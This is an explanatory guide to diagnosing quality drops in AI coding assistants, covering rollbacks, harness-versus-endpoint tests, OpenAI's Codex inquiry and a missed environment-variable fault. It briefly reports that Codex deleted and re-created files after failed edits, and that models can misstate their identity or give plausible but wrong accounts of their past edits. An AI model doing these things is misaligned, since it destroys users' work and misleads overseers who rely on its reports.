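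### Rolling back before the cause is known

A rollback can end the harm long before anyone understands the cause. Suppose a service handles 10,000 coding tasks an hour and its success rate drops by 4 percentage points. That is 400 extra failures an hour, so leaving the system running during a five-hour investigation would mean 2,000 more failed tasks. Taking ten minutes to save evidence before the rollback would add only about 67. That delay is usually worth it, but not if the assistant is deleting customers' files.

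An operator should roll back early when the harm is serious or growing and the old version is known to work. But the old version may have a security hole, or it may be unable to read conversations that the new version saved. If nobody has confirmed the drop yet, the rollback could also remove useful improvements for no benefit.

Rolling back destroys evidence. It usually restarts the machines, which erases their memory, and it removes the new version from the live traffic in which the fault appeared. A fault that depends on batch size may never reappear on a test machine with little traffic. If the rollback reverses 12 changes together, recovery suggests that at least one of them mattered but doesn't show which. And if the real cause was a temporary overload that ended in the same hour, the operator will wrongly blame the new version.

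The operator can avoid most of this loss by taking a few affected machines out of traffic and leaving them as they are. When the harm is mild, the operator can also roll back only a random half of the machines for an hour. Both halves then receive the same kind of traffic at the same time, so a difference between them can't come from a change in workload.

A rollback can also be too narrow. In August 2025, Anthropic rolled back an update to its serving software for Opus 4.1, then found that Opus 4 had the same fault, according to a notice Willison quotes in *claude degraded quality*. After any rollback, the operator should check where else the same change was deployed.

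### The two-by-two test

In the invented case, suppose the company has kept Monday's harness and the provider still runs Monday's version of the model at a second address. The company can then run its 500 tasks on all four combinations:

| | Old endpoint | New endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 85% | 85% |
| New harness | 81% | 81% |

The new harness lowers the score by 4 points with either endpoint, and switching endpoints doesn't change it with either harness, so the cause is in the harness. The provider may well have changed something on Monday night, but that change didn't lower this score.

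"Harness" here covers everything that differed between the two rows, including the effort setting and the machine that ran the tools. The company has to swap these parts separately. Suppose Monday's file-selection code brings the score back to 85%, while Monday's prompt, tools and effort setting change nothing. If programmers made 16 edits to the file-selection code, the company can find the faulty one in four more tests. The new code may be leaving out files such as the one with the leap-year rule.

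The company should run the four combinations on the same morning and alternate between them. If it ran the old harness on Wednesday and the new one on Thursday, a package server that failed on Thursday would look like a fault in the new harness.

If 8% of tasks flip in each comparison, the gap between two cells has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The 4-point drop is outside that margin, but the endpoint could still have an effect of a point or two that the test missed. Running each combination three times would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points, provided that most flips are noise.

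### When causes interact or overlap

Other causes would produce the same fall from 85% to 81% but fill in the other two cells differently:

| Cause | Both old | New harness only | New endpoint only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness alone | 85% | 81% | 85% | 81% |
| Endpoint alone | 85% | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Two losses that add up | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Loss only in combination | 85% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
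| Either change breaks the same tasks | 85% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| A gain hides part of a loss | 85% | 78% | 88% | 81% |
| Something outside both | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The score could drop only when the new harness and new endpoint are combined if the new harness describes its tools in a format that the old endpoint accepts but the new one misreads. Either change alone could break the same tasks if the harness and the provider both shortened the context, since either cut would remove the file those tasks need. If all four combinations score 81%, the investigator should suspect the grader or the test machine, or check whether the "old" versions are really old.

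The interaction measures how far the effect of one change depends on the other:

$$I = Y_{nn} - Y_{no} - Y_{on} + Y_{oo}$$

Here $Y$ is the score. The first letter stands for the harness and the second for the endpoint, and each is either old ($o$) or new ($n$). $I$ is 81 − 85 − 85 + 85 = −4 for the loss that occurs only in combination, and 81 − 81 − 81 + 85 = +4 for two changes that break the same tasks. It is 0 in the other rows. Because $I$ combines four scores, its margin is wider, about 3.5 points with one run of each combination.

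Engineers who swap parts in only one direction can miss interactions between changes. If the new harness and the new endpoint each break the same tasks, an engineer who starts from the new system and restores only one of the old parts still gets 81%, so both changes look harmless. If the loss occurs only when the two changes are combined, an engineer who starts from the old system and adds one new part at a time never sees a drop. Engineers can avoid both problems by swapping each part in both directions. With five parts, that takes 12 runs (the old system, the new system, and five swaps from each), compared with 32 for every possible combination.

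Causes can also overlap in time, as they did in the Claude Code incident of 2026. Running the two-by-two test on a single morning can't reconstruct several weeks of overlapping faults, so the investigator has to repeat the test for each period in which the pattern of complaints changed.

### From observations to likely causes

| Observation | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All users' results fall in the same hour | Provider's deployment, routing or redirected name | Compare the model names returned before and after |
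| Each user's results fall after a client update | Harness | Reinstall the previous version |
| Bad answers come from one machine | Damaged memory or processor | Remove the machine from traffic, then run known-answer tests |
| Bad answers come from one type of chip | Kernel or compiler fault | Run the same checkpoint on another type |
| Failures occur only in long or resumed sessions | Context cuts, compaction or caching | Try the same task in a new session |
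| Only one account has worse results | Safety rerouting, usage limit or feature flag | Send the same request from a colleague's account |
| Results fall only at busy hours | Overload, timeouts or fallback models | Separate errors from wrong answers, and log the model name |
| Answers become shorter or stop early | Lower effort, a length instruction or an output limit | Set the effort explicitly and read the stop reason |
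| Answers contain stray characters or switch language | Sampling or kernel fault, or flipped bits | Group the bad answers by machine and software version |
| The model's commands are right but run slowly or fail | Tool or local environment | Run the same command in an ordinary terminal |
| Skill falls in some subjects, and the weights' hash is new | Retraining | Run the old checkpoint in the same software |
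| Answers look right but fail the test | Grader or answer format | Regrade Monday's answers |
| Fixed tests hold steady while users' success falls | Changed workload, or a condition the tests lack | Compare the types of request, then replay users' failures |

These are starting points, since most symptoms have more than one explanation. Two observations together are much more useful than one. Responses that switch language on every machine after a software update suggest a sampling bug, whereas the same symptom on a single machine suggests a hardware fault.

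### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI carried out an investigation of this kind in October 2025, after users complained that Codex had become worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its own use of the tool or in its main product figures, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time. It announced a plan on 24 October and published the results a week later.

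The day after the announcement, OpenAI released version 0.50 of the Codex client with a better feedback command. Users could label a session as a bug or a bad result and describe what had happened. Engineers could then trace that session through the company's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A separate team spent the week proposing causes and either rejecting each one or fixing what it found.

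OpenAI also moved all its employees onto the setup that outside customers used. It removed over 60 feature flags and was working on removing 80 more. Sixty independent on-off switches allow about a billion billion configurations, so no team could test them all. But if one of those flags had been causing trouble, removing them would have fixed the problem without revealing which one was responsible, just as a large rollback does.

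The investigation found several small faults:

| Finding | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse performance on some older hardware | Tests on each type of hardware, with some support from user retention | Removed that hardware |
| Lower accuracy after each compaction in a session | User feedback, then tests | Avoided summaries of summaries, and added a warning |
| Model deletes and re-creates a file when an edit fails | User reports | Planned limits on risky sequences of edits |
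| Model retries slow tasks with ever longer time limits | A few reported sessions | Planned better handling of long-running tasks |
| Model switches language in mid-sentence | Reports traced to a sampling bug | Prepared a fix |

For the hardware finding, OpenAI trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from hour to hour. The inputs included client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. Retention is an indirect measure of performance, because people also stop working for unrelated reasons. Older machines might also serve different users or get more use at different times of day. The direct tests on each type of hardware are therefore better evidence, but OpenAI didn't publish their scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

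The language switches came from a bug in constrained sampling, in which the software blocks tokens that would break a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and one English answer about a C# program ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

The compaction finding probably mattered to the most people, since a growing share of sessions used compaction. According to OpenAI's notes, version 0.40.0 made GPT-5-Codex the default model and began to compact its conversations automatically at 220,000 tokens. This helps explain the growth, because users who updated could get more compactions without working any differently.

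OpenAI ruled out other possible causes. It reviewed over 100 code changes to the Responses API, the layer that turns a request into tokens, and compared the exact tokens that several months of versions had sent to the model. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which it judged harmless. It also tested web search, two months of prompt changes, and every client version from 0.40 onward, and found no loss of capability. Version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. But the client tests started at 0.40, so they couldn't detect a loss that 0.40 itself introduced, for example through automatic compaction.

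OpenAI said it had found no single large issue that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of smaller faults and changes in use over time, including more complicated setups with more tools attached. The findings are consistent with that explanation, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the decline each fault explained, or whether together they explained all of it.

### The client fault that the inquiry missed

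That week, the Codex client already contained a fault that OpenAI did not report. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) made "process hardening" automatic in released versions of the client. This start-up code protects a program from tampering, and users previously had to switch it on. Michael Bolin, the engineer who made the change, wrote that he saw no advantage in leaving it optional.

The code also removed environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Two of them, `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` on Linux and `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH` on Macs, list folders where a program should look for shared libraries. Attackers can misuse them to load malicious code, so removing them improves security somewhat. But some scientific and GPU software needs them to find its fast mathematical libraries. When Codex ran such software, the software might use a slow library or run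 on the CPU instead of the GPU, often without an error message.

The software developer John Zachary Fitch reported the fault in January 2026 as issue 8945 on Codex's GitHub page. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch writes that a user could detect it by printing the variable in an ordinary terminal and then inside Codex, where it was empty. In his test, the fault made a matrix calculation about 11 times slower, taking 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239.

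OpenAI's records support the main points. In the notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI credited Fitch's investigation and wrote that the missing variables had caused slowdowns of more than ten times. Its fix removed the hardening from the client but kept it in a separate proxy program. According to the fix's description, the hardening hadn't been a response to any known security issue. The description also cites issue 8472, which has a lower number than Fitch's issue and was therefore opened earlier. The code history in *Agent IDE*, a project based on Codex, dates the fix to the evening of 8 January in California. It was already 9 January in Europe, which matches Fitch's date.

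Some details of Fitch's account need correcting or more evidence. He names 0.43.0 as the first affected version, but OpenAI lists the change in its notes for 0.44.0, so anyone bisecting the client should test both. He writes that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks, but the company describes about one week of work. He found the cause, but Bolin wrote the code for the fix. He also says some GPU work ran 100 to 300 times slower, but he gives no measurement of this like the one for the matrix calculation.

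OpenAI's tests of client versions compared releases from before and after the change, so they could have caught the problem. The most likely reason they didn't is that the test machines didn't depend on the missing variables. Development builds also skipped the hardening, so an engineer working on one wouldn't have seen the fault. The same start-up code had already caused a crash that, according to OpenAI's fix for that bug, the engineer could reproduce only in a release build.

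The later discovery doesn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion. The fault slowed down tools without changing the model's answers, affected only some setups, and began two weeks after the launch that prompted the complaints. It could still have made some tasks fail. At one-eleventh of the normal speed, a two-minute test suite would take 22 minutes, and an agent with a ten-minute limit would time out before getting the result. OpenAI had noticed sessions in which the model retried tasks with longer and longer limits, but nobody has shown that this fault caused them.

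A negative finding therefore applies only to the conditions the investigators tested. If 300 sessions chosen at random from all users show no fault, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of sessions. But if all 300 ran on identical test machines, they provide little more evidence about users' computers than one session would. An investigator who finds nothing should list the versions, hardware, session lengths and local setups tested, so that users can see whether theirs was included.

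### How much the model's own account is worth

Operators can't rely on the assistant to tell them what has changed, however fluent its answer. A language model has no record of which checkpoint the server loaded, how many bits store each weight or which machine is running it, unless someone puts that information into the prompt. Even its name often comes from the system prompt, so if a router sends the request to a weaker model with the same prompt, that model may give the stronger one's name.

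Without such a prompt, models sometimes give the wrong name because their training text includes other models' answers. Kun Li, Shichao Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that about a quarter confused their identity. Comparisons of the models' outputs suggested that the confusion came from hallucination rather than from developers secretly copying another model. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that the model was replaced. A sudden change in how often it gives each name is better evidence, but only because any fixed prompt can reveal a change in the output.

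Experiments on introspection give a little more support to models' reports about their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the internal pattern for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no text from which to guess the answer. But Lindsey knew which concept he had inserted, so he could check each reply. An operator facing an unknown fault can't check replies this way, and detecting an inserted concept is very different from detecting a rounded weight or a faulty kernel.

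A model's explanation of its past work is also unreliable if the harness has deleted the reasoning behind it. If a user had asked during Claude Code's caching bug why the model had edited a function, the model would have had to produce a reason from the remaining text, and that reason could easily have been plausible but wrong.

Models can be good at analysing records of a fault even when they have no special knowledge of its cause. Claude wrote the Laurenzo audit from logs of its own sessions. The audit's counts of file reads and interruptions were valuable, and anyone with the logs could recalculate them. Its explanation was weaker, because it linked the decline to a change that, as bcherny replied, only hid the reasoning text. OpenAI also credits Codex with helping to analyse data and run tests in its own inquiry.

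An operator can also ask the model which tools or files it has in its context. If it doesn't mention the file with the leap-year rule, the operator has reason to check the request log, which shows whether the file was sent.

### What a customer can do from outside

A customer usually can't run Monday's endpoint again, but its saved results can fill one cell of the two-by-two test. The company has Monday's 85% for the old harness on the old endpoint. On today's endpoint, it gets 85% with the old harness and 81% with the new one. It has no result for the new harness on the old endpoint, so it can't tell whether the new harness is faulty by itself or fails only in combination with the new endpoint. Either way, restoring the old harness solves the immediate problem.

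If the model also scores 81% today with the old harness, the company should check its grader and test machine before it blames the provider. It can then try the same model on another cloud platform, or a dated snapshot if the provider offers one.

The company should also find out which model answered. A subscriber's detailed Codex log, posted on Hacker News in February 2026, contained the model's name. In April, Vaughan wrote in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) that rerouting shows up in an on-screen notice and in the model field of the response logs. In June, however, Vaughan stated that Codex sessions signed in through a ChatGPT account don't show which model answered. The client may have changed between these reports, so customers should search their own detailed logs before assuming the information is missing.

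Trying a colleague's account can reveal whether a restriction applies to only one account. OpenAI at first applied its checks for cyberattacks to whole accounts, so two programmers at the same company could have received answers from different models under the same name. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

Public trackers can show whether other customers have the same problem, but many use small samples. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of a tracker for Claude Code, a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, objected that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks, five or ten times a day. On 50 tasks, a 4-point drop is a difference of only two tasks. He also pointed out that overloaded servers could affect the score, and another commenter replied that a tracker ought to measure that kind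 of decline. A tracker could satisfy both of them by recording errors separately from wrong answers.

The complaints behind that discussion did have a real cause. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, replied in the thread that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th, and he told users to update their client. A customer who had turned off automatic updates to preserve evidence would have kept the fault until someone read that message, so it is best to freeze one machine and let the others update.

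If the evidence suggests that the provider caused the drop, the customer should send it a short, exact report. This should include the exact request and its identifier, the time, an older good answer, the client version and how often the failure recurs. If the product has a feedback command, the customer should run it from the failing session, because the provider may be able to trace that session to a machine. Meanwhile, the customer can restore the last version that worked or move urgent tasks to another model.

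### What a useful public incident report contains

Many public notices give customers little useful information. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025) lists when the company identified a problem, applied a remedy and declared recovery, but gives no cause. In GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), the company had to wait for its upstream provider to confirm the repair, and promised a detailed analysis later. Both notices concern failed requests, which customers can see. A notice about a drop in quality needs more detail, because customers may already have used the bad answers.

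Anthropic's August 2025 notice, which Willison quotes, was short but more useful. It gave the start and end of the Opus 4.1 fault (17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August), listed symptoms such as malformed answers and trouble with tools, and identified a specific software rollout as the cause. A customer could compare those 56.5 hours with its own logs.

A full report should also give the affected platforms and client versions, the share of requests and of users affected, and the size of the loss on a named test. The two shares can differ greatly, as they did when Anthropic's sticky routing concentrated a small percentage of bad answers on certain users. The report should also explain how the company found the cause and why its usual tests missed it. Anthropic's report on Claude Code does this well for the change in reasoning effort, explaining what the company's tests had shown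 and why the company accepted the trade-off.

Unlike most such reports, OpenAI's Codex report lists the possible causes that the company tested and ruled out. Customers can skip those, and outsiders can look for gaps in the tests. The report would have been more useful if it had also included the hardware scores and described the test machines. A user who relied on `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` might then have noticed that OpenAI hadn't tested a setup like theirs.

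The report should also include instructions for customers. Some faults end when the provider repairs its servers, but others remain until the user updates the client or starts a new session. Customers may need to recheck work that the assistant finished during the incident. If the report gives exact times and model names, they can limit that check to the answers the fault could have affected.
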